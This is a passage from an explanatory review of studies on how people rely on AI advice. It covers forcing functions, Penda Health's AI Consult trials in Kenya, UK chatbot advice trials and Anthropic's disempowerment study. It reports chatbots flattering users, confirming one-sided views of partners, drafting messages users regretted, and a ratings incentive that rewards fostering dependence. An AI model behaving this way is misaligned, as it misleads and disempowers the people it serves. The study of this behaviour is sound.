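*Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) repeats a well-known finding from the meal experiment, that users gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. The evidence is weaker than this suggests. Participants rated the forcing functions as more complex than plain explanations (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale), but they did not report significantly less trust in the AI or significantly less willingness to use it often.

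The main evidence for the trade-off is a correlation. People who trusted and liked a system more did worse when its suggestions were wrong. Comfortable designs may make people less careful, in which case a company that chooses its interface by user ratings would tend to choose one that leads people to miss errors. Or trusting people may follow more advice whatever the design, in which case making the interface less pleasant would not help.

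Buçinca and colleagues also measured *need for cognition*, a trait that reflects how much someone enjoys effortful thinking, and split participants at the median. On the full task, when the AI was wrong, forcing raised correct answers from 2% to 11% among people high in the trait and from 3% to 6% among those low in it. Only the gain in the high group was significant. That group benefited most from forcing, but they trusted the AI less and were less keen to use it than when they had plain explanations. People low in the trait rated the two about the same.

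Buçinca and colleagues warn that forcing functions could widen the gap between people who already think hard and people who don't. But for the simpler choice of which ingredient to remove, both halves of the sample improved by a similar amount (from 8% to 29% and from 9% to 26%). A significant gain in only one half is also weak evidence that the gains differed. *AI Watchdog* reports a later experiment that gives the warning some support. Three forcing functions did not reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, particularly among those low in need for cognition.

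### When the first answer becomes the anchor

Recording a judgement first keeps people from anchoring on the AI's answer, but they may then anchor on their own. This may be partly why players in the bargaining game so rarely changed their minds about an offer after hearing from the AI coach.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) examined 206 cases in which people's first answers differed from the AI's. The odds of switching to the AI's answer were 42% lower for each extra point of confidence in the first answer, on a five-point scale. The analysis controlled for whether the person and the AI were right, so the accuracy of the first answers doesn't explain the result. But it covered only 27 people, and the researchers devised it after collecting the data. It also doesn't show that recording a first answer made people more stubborn, because confident people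 might resist advice even if they saw it before answering.

Other evidence suggests that people who commit to an answer can still learn from advice. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants were right 45.7% of the time before they read an AI's analysis and 57.5% afterwards. Analyses from all but one of the models also did some harm. Some participants' written reasons suggest that they changed their minds after focusing on one detail the AI had emphasised, so making a first judgement did not fully protect them. These before-and-after figures can't show whether people would have done better or worse if they had seen the analysis first.

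Studies that directly compare deciding before and after seeing the AI's answer are more useful. Buçinca and colleagues cite a 2019 study by Green and Chen in which people made better decisions when they first decided on their own, before seeing the algorithm's recommendation. *Who Goes First?* (2022) made the same comparison with 19 veterinary radiologists, who either saw the AI's findings immediately or made a provisional diagnosis first. It suggests that AI may help most when it disrupts a clinician's thinking least, which is an argument against forcing experts to record an answer first.

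The timing of an AI's supporting analysis may matter less than the timing of its answer. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), people predicted incomes or whether defendants would reoffend, with an AI's predictions to help them. Some also received a written analysis from a language model, either piece by piece or all at once. Neither format significantly changed accuracy, over-reliance or under-reliance compared with no analysis.

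### Questions about an AI's plan

People now often use AI for tasks such as writing a report, which have no single answer they could guess in advance. The AI lists the steps it will take and then writes a draft. Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking people questions about this plan would help them judge the draft. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews and tidying up the minutes of a council meeting. Three of the plans contained a deliberate error, which carried over into the draft. Participants read the plan and draft, rated how ready both were to use, answered any questions, then rated them again and wrote feedback. They therefore had to think after seeing the AI's work but before accepting it.

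The researchers assigned each person to one of four conditions:

- **Assumptions.** Participants picked at least one step in the plan and worked out what the AI must have assumed, either choosing from a list or writing their own answer.
- **What if.** They picked the most critical step and considered what would happen if it failed or changed.
- **Both.** They answered the assumptions question and then the what-if question.
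- **None.** They clicked a button to proceed.

Over-reliance meant accepting a draft that contained an error. It was lowest with the assumptions question and highest with the what-if question. This was the only significant difference between conditions, so neither question, alone or combined with the other, differed significantly from the plain button. The paper's headline claim that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" is therefore true only in comparison with the what-if question, which may have increased over-reliance.

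The accuracy results conflict. In the raw data, people who answered the assumptions question were the most accurate. But in a statistical model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks, they were the least accurate, at 33%, compared with 52% for the plain button and 58% for the what-if question. Ghosh and colleagues describe the two analyses as consistent, but as written they contradict each other. The most likely explanation is that the model counted mistakes as successes, since it also reverses the order of task difficulty, making tasks with errors look easier than those without. If so, the assumptions question did better than the main comparisons suggest. Until the researchers clear this up, the experiment only weakly supports any of the questions.

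The results are somewhat reassuring about friction. Under-reliance, which here meant rejecting a draft that had no error, was highest among people who only clicked the button, although the differences were not significant. The questions did not significantly increase people's overall mental effort either. Participants rated the two questions together as the most helpful, yet answering both did not significantly reduce over-reliance. In separate interviews with 12 people, some said the questions had sent them back to parts of the plan or source material that they had skipped. That may be more useful than a delay, since a person can wait 30 seconds without thinking about the plan.

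### Descriptions and opposing advice instead of a verdict

An interface can also leave out the recommendation. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* reports an experiment in which 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to a mental health crisis. Without AI, their decisions showed no bias. When a biased AI recommended what to do, both groups called the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the same AI only flagged a feature of the case, their decisions stayed unbiased.

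Flags worked well here because they let people rely on their own judgement, which was already free of the bias. If the AI's recommendations had been better than the clinicians' judgement, weakening the AI's influence might have harmed patients.

Another possibility is to show people the case against their own view, which they may welcome more than designers expect. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisers on everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. The researchers first measured each person's values. One adviser recommended the option those values favoured, for reasons the person shared. Another recommended the same option for different reasons. The third appealed to the person's values but argued for the opposite option, for example that the extra pay from a promotion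 is also a way to care for one's children. Participants chose this third adviser most often, in 40% of cases. The study measured whom people wanted to ask, not whether the advice improved their decisions. The researchers also inferred people's preferred options from their values instead of asking them, so some may have chosen the third adviser because they agreed with it.

### Repeated use

The experiments with meals, products and writing plans each took about ten minutes to an hour, so they can't show what happens when someone faces the same question forty times a day for a year. That person might develop a habit of thinking first, or learn to type any answer that makes the AI's suggestion appear. *AI Watchdog* says that the advantage of forcing functions over explanations was found in single-shot decision tasks. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm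 Exposure* (2026) recommends ways to design experiments that follow people over repeated use.

Buçinca and colleagues suggest saving the strictest forcing functions for the small share of cases where they are likely to improve the decision, based on how uncertain the AI is and how much the person enjoys thinking. This would take less time and lose fewer correct answers on the cases where the AI is reliable. People might also be less likely to dismiss rarer interruptions out of habit. However, the system would have to predict which cases need them, and it would not protect people when the AI was confidently wrong.

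## AI that checks a person's decision: the studies in Kenyan clinics

An AI can also wait until a person has made a decision and interrupt only when it detects a problem. This makes the person think first without adding a delay to every case. The largest tests of this arrangement were at Penda Health, a company with 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree but diagnose and prescribe on their own.

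Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes one visit. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer, thought a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose had a cold. A yellow box on her screen then showed advice to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She listened to his heart, heard an abnormal sound and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. This was consultation because the alert prompted her to examine the boy further and she judged for herself what she heard.

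### The first version, which officers had to ask

Penda introduced the tool, AI Consult, in February 2024 as a button in its electronic medical record. Officers who wanted advice clicked it, and a language model from OpenAI commented on their notes. *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues, 2026) found that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits in eight months. However, officers often skipped the tool when they felt confident about a case, so it could not help those who were confident but wrong.

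In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits in which officers had clicked the button to ask for the AI's advice. In 62% of these visits, the officer changed nothing in response. The AI gave potentially harmful advice in 115 visits, and officers followed it at least partly in 67 of them (58%), but they acted on only about 22% of its beneficial advice.

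A general habit among officers of leaving their notes alone could explain both figures more simply than a preference for bad advice over good. When the researchers audited the most serious cases, most involved omissions, such as the AI endorsing a wrong treatment that the officer had already written down. An officer who left that treatment in place would count as following harmful advice without having changed anything.

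### How the second version works

Penda rebuilt the tool in January 2025 so that it checks every visit without being asked. Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, describe the steps:

1. The officer fills in a field of the record, such as the clinical notes, tests, diagnosis or medicines, and moves on to the next.
2. The software sends everything in the record so far to OpenAI's GPT-4o, with instructions that include Kenyan guidelines and examples of minor and serious problems.
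3. The model returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action, on average in under three seconds.
4. Green appears as a tick and needs no action. Yellow appears as a bell, which the officer can open or ignore. Red opens a pop-up that the officer must read and acknowledge before continuing.
5. The officer changes the entry or leaves it as it is. After a change, the model checks again.

AI Consult can interrupt a clinical officer with advice, but she has to write a plan before it comments, and that plan stands unless she changes it. This limits how far the AI's judgment can replace hers. However, she could still type a careless note and wait for the model to fix it, or copy its suggestions into the record without much thought.

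Penda experimented with when to check the record. It first considered doing so when the patient left for the pharmacy or laboratory, but by then officers had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back.

The three colours are meant to prevent *alert fatigue*, in which people see so many warnings that they start to ignore them. Only red alerts interrupt, so the main design question is which problems should trigger one. Penda kept red alerts for missing vital signs, such as temperature and pulse, but relaxed the rule for gaps in the patient's history after testing produced too many alerts. Testers also found a fault: acknowledging one red alert triggered a check of the next section before it was finished, which produced another red alert. Even after these changes, the first check of at least one part of the record came back red in about 45% of visits when the rollout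 began, and some officers still complained about the number of alerts.

### The 2025 rollout

From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave the new version to a randomly chosen half of the officers in each of 15 clinics. Korom and colleagues report on 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579. A panel of 108 physicians graded the records of 5,666 of these visits without knowing which officers had the AI. They scored each part of the record from 1 to 5, and a 1 or 2 counted as an error.

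Officers had the first month to get used to the tool. The main results come from the next seven weeks, when managers also pressed officers to act on alerts. The table shows how much less often officers with AI Consult made errors, with 95% confidence intervals.

| Type of error | Reduction in first month | Reduction in main period |
|---|---|---|
| History and examination | 17% (5 to 27) | 32% (22 to 41) |
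| Choice of tests | 14% (3 to 24) | 10% (1 to 19) |
| Diagnosis | 6% (−6 to 17) | 16% (7 to 24) |
| Treatment | 4% (−3 to 11) | 13% (7 to 18) |

In the main period, clinicians with the AI made one fewer diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one fewer treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that graders found diagnostic errors in about 29% of visits with the AI, compared with 35% without it, and treatment errors in about 49%, compared with 57%.

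However, the graders saw only the records, and officers with AI Consult wrote longer notes than those without it (about 600 characters against 490 by the end). Some of the improvement may therefore be better record-keeping rather than better care, especially in history and examination, where an officer who asked the right question but didn't write down the answer would appear to have made an error. Two physicians grading the same record also agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error, though such random disagreement would tend to hide a real difference between the groups rather than create a false one.

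OpenAI funded the study, took part in the analysis and reporting, and selected the physicians who graded the records, and several of its employees co-wrote the paper. The graders did not know who had the AI, which protects against favouritism in the scores but not against choices about what to analyse or emphasise. The reduction in treatment errors was larger when OpenAI's own models graded the records (about 20%) than when the physicians did. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because officers had adapted their notes to suit a similar model.

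### Getting officers to act on alerts

Penda's managers mainly tracked the *left in red* rate, the share of visits in which the final check of at least one part of the record was still red. They could also calculate it for officers without AI Consult, because the model checked those officers' records without showing them the results.

At first, the left-in-red rate was 35% to 40% in both groups, so the alerts were changing little. Managers responded by presenting real cases in which an officer had acted on a red alert and improved the patient's care. They chose a skilled colleague at each clinic to coach the others. They asked officers to type notes during the visit rather than afterwards, when the patient might already have collected the medicine. They also sent each officer their own left-in-red rate and their rank among their peers. The rate fell to 20% among officers with AI Consult and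 stayed at about 40% among the rest.

The larger error reductions in the main period may not be due to the coaching, because other things changed as well. During the first month, Penda adjusted the tool's instructions and sped it up, as it had often been too slow to be useful. Red alerts did not always appear early on, and officers gained experience over time. The confidence intervals for the two periods also overlap. To isolate the effect of coaching, Penda would have had to coach only some of the officers who had the AI.

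The left-in-red rate also has a weakness as a target, because an officer who rightly rejects a red alert makes her score worse. The physicians found no diagnostic error in 54% of visits left in red for diagnosis, and no treatment error in 32% of those left in red for treatment. Pushing the rate towards zero could therefore lead officers to abandon some sound decisions and let the AI decide for them.

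The physicians also found diagnostic errors in 21% of visits that ended with a green tick for diagnosis, and treatment errors in 34% of those that ended with a green tick for treatment. A clinical officer who takes green as approval could miss these errors.

Officers showed signs of learning from the tool. The share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with AI Consult, but stayed at 45% to 50% among those without it. This counts against the worry that officers would write careless notes and leave the model to correct them. It also contrasts with the apparent skill loss among colonoscopy doctors. However, the model assigned the red ratings, so officers may partly have learned what triggers one. The study did not test whether officers still made fewer errors once the tool was switched off.

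### The randomised trial

Better records matter mainly if patients' health improves. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) reports a trial of whether AI Consult improved it. The trial began at all 16 clinics four days after the rollout ended. The researchers randomly assigned 103 officers to work with or without the tool and enrolled 9,691 patients. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool, but had no role in the trial's design, analysis or reporting.

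The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. This included returning to a clinic with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned higher-level care, and suffering harm or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Research assistants phoned patients on days 3 and 14, and a panel of six Kenyan family physicians decided which events counted as treatment failures. Neither the callers nor the panel knew which officers had the AI.

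Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with AI Consult (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%), an unadjusted odds ratio of about 1.08. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, the odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 means that failure was less likely with the AI, so the adjustment reversed the direction of the estimated effect.

This can happen when two groups are spread unevenly across clinics with different failure rates. In an invented example, one clinic sees sicker patients than the other.

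| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 30 of 1,000 fail (3.0%) | 16 of 400 fail (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 4 of 400 fail (1.0%) | 13 of 1,000 fail (1.3%) |
| Both clinics | 34 of 1,400 fail (2.4%) | 29 of 1,400 fail (2.1%) |

Patients do better with the AI at each clinic but worse overall, because most patients with the AI are at the clinic where treatment fails more often. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox.

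The real trial was uneven in this way. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI Consult and 401 saw one without, while at Pipeline the numbers were 90 and 585. The trial's tables give the number of patients at each clinic but not the number of failures, so this explanation is likely but not certain. A few busy officers with unusually high or low failure rates could have had a similar effect.

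The adjusted ratio is the better estimate because it mostly compares officers working in similar conditions. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the AI. These estimates are weaker support than 14 independent results would be, because the statistical model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

### Neither a benefit nor its absence

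The confidence interval runs from 45% lower odds of failure with the AI to 8% higher odds. In absolute terms, the researchers' best estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more. The trial therefore doesn't establish whether AI Consult helps patients, but the range includes benefits that a health system would want, especially since the model costs about four US cents per patient.

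Summaries of the trial often omit this uncertainty. According to its abstract, the AI "did not reduce treatment failure", which is a stronger claim than saying the trial did not detect a reduction. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. That figure is the adjusted fall in the odds of failure, but the number of failures was slightly higher with the AI.

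The tool's effect was hard to measure mainly because treatment rarely failed. The researchers had planned a trial large enough to detect a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%, which is a lot to expect from advice that officers can ignore. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. Fourteen patients with AI Consult and 17 without it died or went to hospital. Reviewers blamed none of these events on the tool, but there were too few to show that it is as safe as ordinary care.

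### Why better decisions may not produce better outcomes

The trial did find better records. Among 2,000 visits that the panel reviewed, officers with AI Consult had roughly 70% higher odds of a better rating for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the notes. But the trial found no clear improvement in specific decisions. Among patients with a fever, for example, officers handled antibiotics correctly in 42% of cases with the AI and 46% without it. That comparison covers only 315 patients, so it could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

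Officers also left much of the advice unused. The panel rated 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Officers followed 20% of the alerts fully, 57% partly and 23% not at all, and the panel considered their response unjustified in 72% of cases. The design kept officers from accepting everything the model suggested, but their under-use of its advice probably reduced the benefit. The trial added no incentives to act on alerts, unlike Penda's earlier rollout.

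Even good advice may have little effect on short-term outcomes because most patients in primary care recover anyway. In the 2025 rollout, physicians found treatment errors in about half of visits, but about 4% of the patients who answered a follow-up call eight days later were not feeling better (3.8% with AI Consult and 4.3% without it, not a significant difference). If the central estimates from both studies are right, the tool prevented about 72 treatment errors but only five treatment failures per 1,000 visits. This comparison is rough because the studies used different graders and definitions, but it suggests that even a large improvement in decisions could improve outcomes only slightly.

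Some outcomes can look better when treatment is worse. In the rollout, patients who received inappropriate medicines were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Korom and colleagues think patients were judging their care by whether they got the medicine they wanted. A clinic that judged its officers by how many patients went elsewhere might therefore reward unnecessary prescriptions.

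A 14-day window also misses benefits that take longer to appear. Untreated high blood pressure can cause a stroke years later, and unnecessary antibiotics contribute to resistance that harms other people. The boy with the heart defect might have recovered from his cold and seemed well two weeks later even if Njeri had sent him home. If his parents reported no problem, the trial would probably have counted that visit as a success.

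The trial may also understate how much the tool could help elsewhere, because Penda already audited its officers' work and many officers in the comparison group had probably used an earlier version of AI Consult and learned from it. The University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* notes that researchers still need to test whether the findings apply in richer countries, where standards of care are already high. Clinicians there might make fewer errors for an AI to catch.

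Both studies used GPT-4o, which newer models have since overtaken. A better model might catch more errors and raise fewer false alarms, which could make officers more willing to act on its alerts. But unlike AI that reads mammograms or other scans, AI Consult works only from what the officer has typed. If she doesn't examine the child or record his heart rate, even a better model can only point out that the information is missing.

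## Personal advice from general-purpose chatbots

At Penda Health, managers set the AI's instructions, coached the officers who used it and tracked how they responded to its alerts. Nobody does this for Ana when she asks a chatbot about her job offer. The company that runs the chatbot, its *provider*, chooses the defaults, such as whether it opens with a verdict and whether it remembers what she wrote last month. If she regrets taking the job, she has to live with the result, and the provider may never hear about it.

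Human advisers with this much influence often work under professional rules. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, use the comparison of doctors, who control patients' access to medicines and shape what patients understand about their own health. Medical institutions recognise the risk and require ethical training, and under medical ethics, doctors must respect patients' choices and act in their interests. A chatbot's provider can write its own rules, but it also has a business reason to please users.

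### The UK AI Security Institute's trial

Up to 20% of people who use large language models regularly ask them for personal advice, according to surveys and usage data cited in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most of these researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In July 2025 they ran a trial with 2,302 adults, broadly representative of the UK population, to test whether people act on such advice.

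Participants chose a topic (health, careers or relationships) and answered questions about their situation. The researchers then randomly assigned them to nine groups, and each person talked to OpenAI's GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Eight groups discussed a personal problem, while the ninth, the control, talked about a hobby or interest. The eight groups covered every combination of three choices in the model's instructions: whether to emphasise safe practice, whether to ask for specific, actionable advice or general advice, and whether to include the person's demographic details and survey answers. A provider makes choices like these for all its users at once.

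Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of people in the eight advice groups reported following the chatbot's advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. Giving the model personal information raised the figure from 73.6% to 77.7% (95% interval for the increase, 0.2 to 8 percentage points). The other two settings had no reliable effect.

The hobby group's result suggests that "following advice" may involve very little. Even when people were chatting about their interests, GPT-4o made a suggestion in about four out of ten replies, and acting on one might have meant trying a new board game. Someone who followed career advice may only have updated her CV. Ana would count as having followed the advice whether she rang her former colleague first or signed immediately, so the trial can't separate consultation from substitution, and 75.6% is not the share of people who let an AI decide for them. However,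 people were more likely to follow advice that had surprised them, which suggests that they were not all just carrying out plans they already had.

Participants may also have misremembered what they did, or given the answer they thought the researchers wanted. These errors would probably affect both groups, so the 16-point difference is more trustworthy than either percentage. But the hobby chats contained much less advice, which could explain some of the difference.

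Luettgau and colleagues are most concerned that people did not seem to follow advice less when more was at stake. AI graders rated how consequential, irreversible and time-consuming each conversation's main recommendation was, and people reported following more than 60% of the recommendations with the highest stakes. This doesn't establish that people ignored the stakes, because the best estimate was that they followed high-stakes advice slightly less often, and the interval around that estimate only just included zero. People who rated their own problem as very severe followed advice least often, although 62% still did. Following advice equally often at all stakes would also be reasonable if the advice were equally good.

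The trial's chatbot differed slightly from the ordinary product because a second AI model checked each reply, and GPT-4o had to replace any that it flagged as harmful. The researchers reviewed the flagged replies and judged 0.09% of all replies to be potentially harmful. Without the filter, 22 people, or about 1%, would have seen at least one. This count excludes any harmful replies that the filter missed. The professionals whose ratings trained the filter also often disagreed about what was harmful.

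### Personal information and repeated use

Personalisation had a small effect, but the model had only one survey to draw on, whereas a commercial chatbot may have months of conversations. Luettgau and colleagues therefore suspect that the effect is larger in everyday use.

A five-day trial at Google DeepMind gives some reason to doubt this. Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, studied 992 people who talked to a chatbot about relationships for 15 to 20 minutes a day. In one group, the chatbot had a summary of a long survey the person had completed. In another, it had summaries of the previous days' conversations, and in the third it had no personal information.

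After the first session, people in both personalised groups were less inclined to take the chatbot's advice than people in the third group. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the chatbot felt intrusive because it already seemed to know them. This can't be the whole explanation, because on the first day the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember. But it had the same personalisation instructions as the survey group's chatbot, and these may have made its advice less appealing. Willingness to take advice then rose in all three groups. The rise was fastest in the survey group, but the reported rates imply that about half of its initial gap with the third group remained on the fifth day.

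The researchers also tested whether people would accept bad suggestions. An AI proposed unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible, and participants believed part of their bonus depended on submitting plausible ones. Neither personalised group accepted significantly more impossible suggestions.

Both trials' results could be correct, because one trial recorded what people felt inclined to do straight after a conversation and the other recorded what they said they had done weeks later. But together they provide little evidence that a chatbot strongly influences people simply because it knows more about them. Repeated use may matter more. Over the week, people in all three groups came to feel closer to the chatbot and rated it as more competent and useful.

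In the memory group and the group without personalisation, people also became less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. People in the survey group did not become less comfortable asking friends and experts. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so the trial can't establish that the chatbot caused the change. If it did, people could lose one of the main checks on a chatbot's advice, since a friend may know things about them that they didn't think to tell the chatbot.

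### Whether following the advice helps

The UK trial also measured well-being, using a single score that combined ten questionnaires covering mood, anxiety, sleep, social life and similar matters. Immediately after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored lower than people who had discussed a hobby, perhaps because talking about a problem lowers people's spirits or talking about a hobby lifts them. By the follow-up, the difference had disappeared (−0.02 on the combined score, with an interval of −0.07 to 0.04). People whose chatbot had personal information were doing slightly better than those whose chatbot had none, but no better than the hobby group.

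People who followed the advice improved more than those who didn't. This link was at least as strong in the hobby group, so the content of the personal advice is unlikely to be the reason. People who are ready to make changes may be more likely both to act on suggestions and to feel better. There was no sign of widespread harm. In every condition, about 6% to 8% of people crossed the threshold that suggests clinical depression or anxiety, or had clearly worse symptoms.

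The paper's title states that AI advice "does not improve their well-being", which is a stronger claim than the comparison supports. The control group also had a pleasant conversation with GPT-4o. Nobody was assigned to discuss their problem with a friend, or to do nothing, so the trial can't show whether the advice was better than those alternatives. Two or three weeks is also too short for many decisions to have any effect. For example, if Ana had accepted the job, she might still have been working out her notice.

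*When AI Gives Advice* (Kumar, Chahal and colleagues, 2026) assessed the quality of chatbots' advice, which well-being scores don't measure. It used 50 requests for help with self-discipline from Reddit, a discussion website. People with experience of giving advice, such as teachers and fitness coaches, compared the most popular human replies with replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5, without knowing which were which. They ranked both models' replies above the human ones, by a wider margin when they considered long-term benefit. GPT-4o also did better than the newer GPT-5 on every measure except *sycophancy*, the tendency to please the user rather than be objective. These rankings are opinions about how well the advice would work, and nobody tested whether it did. But they weaken the assumption that a person who follows a chatbot's advice is giving up something better, especially if the alternative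 is advice from strangers online.

### Asking a chatbot about symptoms

Medical questions often have right answers, so researchers can check whether a chatbot helps people find them. For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 UK adults written scenarios and asked them to imagine having the symptoms. In one, a 20-year-old student suddenly develops a severe headache at the cinema. Participants listed the conditions that might be responsible and chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups had to use a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group could use whatever they normally would at home, and most searched the internet or relied on their own knowledge.

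The models did far better alone than people did with their help.

| | Share of cases with at least one relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Models alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| Models' replies in conversations with participants | 66% to 73%, depending on the model |
| Participants' final answers after using a model | Under 34.5% |

People using a model were significantly worse than the control group at naming a relevant condition, although the paper's abstract describes them as "no better than the control group". The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one. The groups did not differ significantly in choosing what to do. About 43% of answers were correct overall, compared with 56.3% for the models alone.

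Information was lost in both directions between people and the models. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations and found that in 16, the person's first message left out important details. The person mentioned further symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models suggested about two conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Of the conditions that people finally listed, 39% were correct, so people were barely able to tell correct suggestions from incorrect ones. Small differences in wording could also lead to very different advice. Two people described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain to a model in very similar words, but one got advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

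These people consulted the AI rather than deferring to it. If they had instead copied down every condition it mentioned, about two-thirds or more would have named a relevant one, roughly twice as many as did. But about two-thirds of the conditions on their lists would have been wrong, which would not help anyone decide whether to call an ambulance. They could not have reached 94.9% by deferring to the AI, because the models achieved that score with a complete description written by doctors. Patients at home have to work out which details to report, a problem that doctors in a clinic largely solve by asking questions.

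The participants were not ill or frightened, and the models date from 2024. Newer models have more medical knowledge, but Bean and colleagues think this may not improve results for real users, since lack of knowledge was not the main problem. Models that ask better questions might help more. Developers would need to test this on people, because patients simulated by a language model named a relevant condition 61% of the time, far more often than the human participants did.

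### Disempowerment in everyday conversations

Trials can't easily reproduce how people use chatbots in private over long periods. Sharma and colleagues, two of whom worked at Anthropic, studied 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025. They wanted to know how often a conversation might leave someone *situationally disempowered*, which they define as when a person has inaccurate beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that are not authentically their own, or acts against their values.

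A conversation rarely reveals a person's real values, so the researchers mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, the opportunity for disempowerment to occur. They distinguished three kinds.

| Kind of potential | How it arises | Example of a severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The AI could lead the user to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion about a government plot |
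| Value judgement distortion | The user leaves moral judgements to the AI | The user trusts only the AI's ethical guidance |
| Action distortion | The user leaves value-laden decisions or actions to the AI | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

For values and actions, the bottom of the scale resembles consultation, since the AI helps people clarify what they want while they remain in charge. The top resembles substitution or delegation. But Sharma and colleagues do not count all deference as disempowering. If Ana asks Claude to write her resignation letter and it expresses what she means, she isn't disempowered. They count the loss of a skill as disempowering only if the person needs it to understand the world or act on her values.

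One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the rest. Reality distortion was the most common of the three kinds of severe potential, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 such conversations daily.

Such potential was more common in personal conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of at least one kind, as did about 5% of those on health and wellness. The figure was below 1% in software development, which accounted for about 40% of conversations. (These percentages include moderate cases, so they are not comparable with the 0.076%.) In the worrying conversations about relationships, Claude often called a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic" after hearing one side,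 or wrote messages that the user apparently sent word for word.

A conversation can have disempowerment potential without harming the user. A doctor's influence over a patient also creates such potential, yet most patients are better off for seeing one. The researchers looked separately for signs of actual harm, and found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. Some users had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

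These figures could be too low, because someone who regrets a message may never return to tell the chatbot. They could also be too high, because when cases are this rare, wrongly flagging even a small share of all conversations can account for much of the total. The main check on the ratings was also lenient. More than 95% of them were within one level of a human's rating, but the scale has only four levels, so a moderate case rated as severe would pass.

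### Why providers might encourage dependence

Claude's users can rate a conversation with a thumbs up or thumbs down. In a separate sample of rated conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that, for each of the three kinds of disempowerment potential, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs up than average.

This suggests a commercial incentive. A provider that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings, or keeps whichever version users like best, may end up with one that gives verdicts and ready-made messages even when people would be better off thinking for themselves. Other evidence supports this. People rated having to wait for an AI's answer as more complex than getting it immediately, and few players in the bargaining game wanted the coach again. In Kumar and colleagues' survey of 148 undergraduates, many preferred to discuss a personal problem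 with a friend-like AI or an ordinary chatbot than with one that acted as a coach.

The ratings do not prove that people prefer to be disempowered. Users who ask for a verdict may be pleased to get any direct answer, and nobody knows how they would have rated a reply that helped them reach their own. Most users don't rate conversations, and those who do may be unusual. When people showed signs of having acted against their values, their ratings were well below average, so providers can use ratings to detect harm that users notice. Ratings don't reveal harm that users fail to notice, and conversations in which people had apparently adopted false beliefs were still rated above average.

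Sharma and colleagues also tested a *preference model*, which developers train to predict the replies people will prefer and then use to train the chatbot. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering replies and had Claude produce 32 replies to each. Choosing the replies that the preference model scored highest did not much change how common disempowering replies were. The model had also learned to score honest and harmless replies highly, which may have offset the effect of user approval. So the incentive is plausible, but the study doesn't show that it has affected Claude. Among rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but the researchers could not tell whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed.

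### Providers' rules on personal decisions

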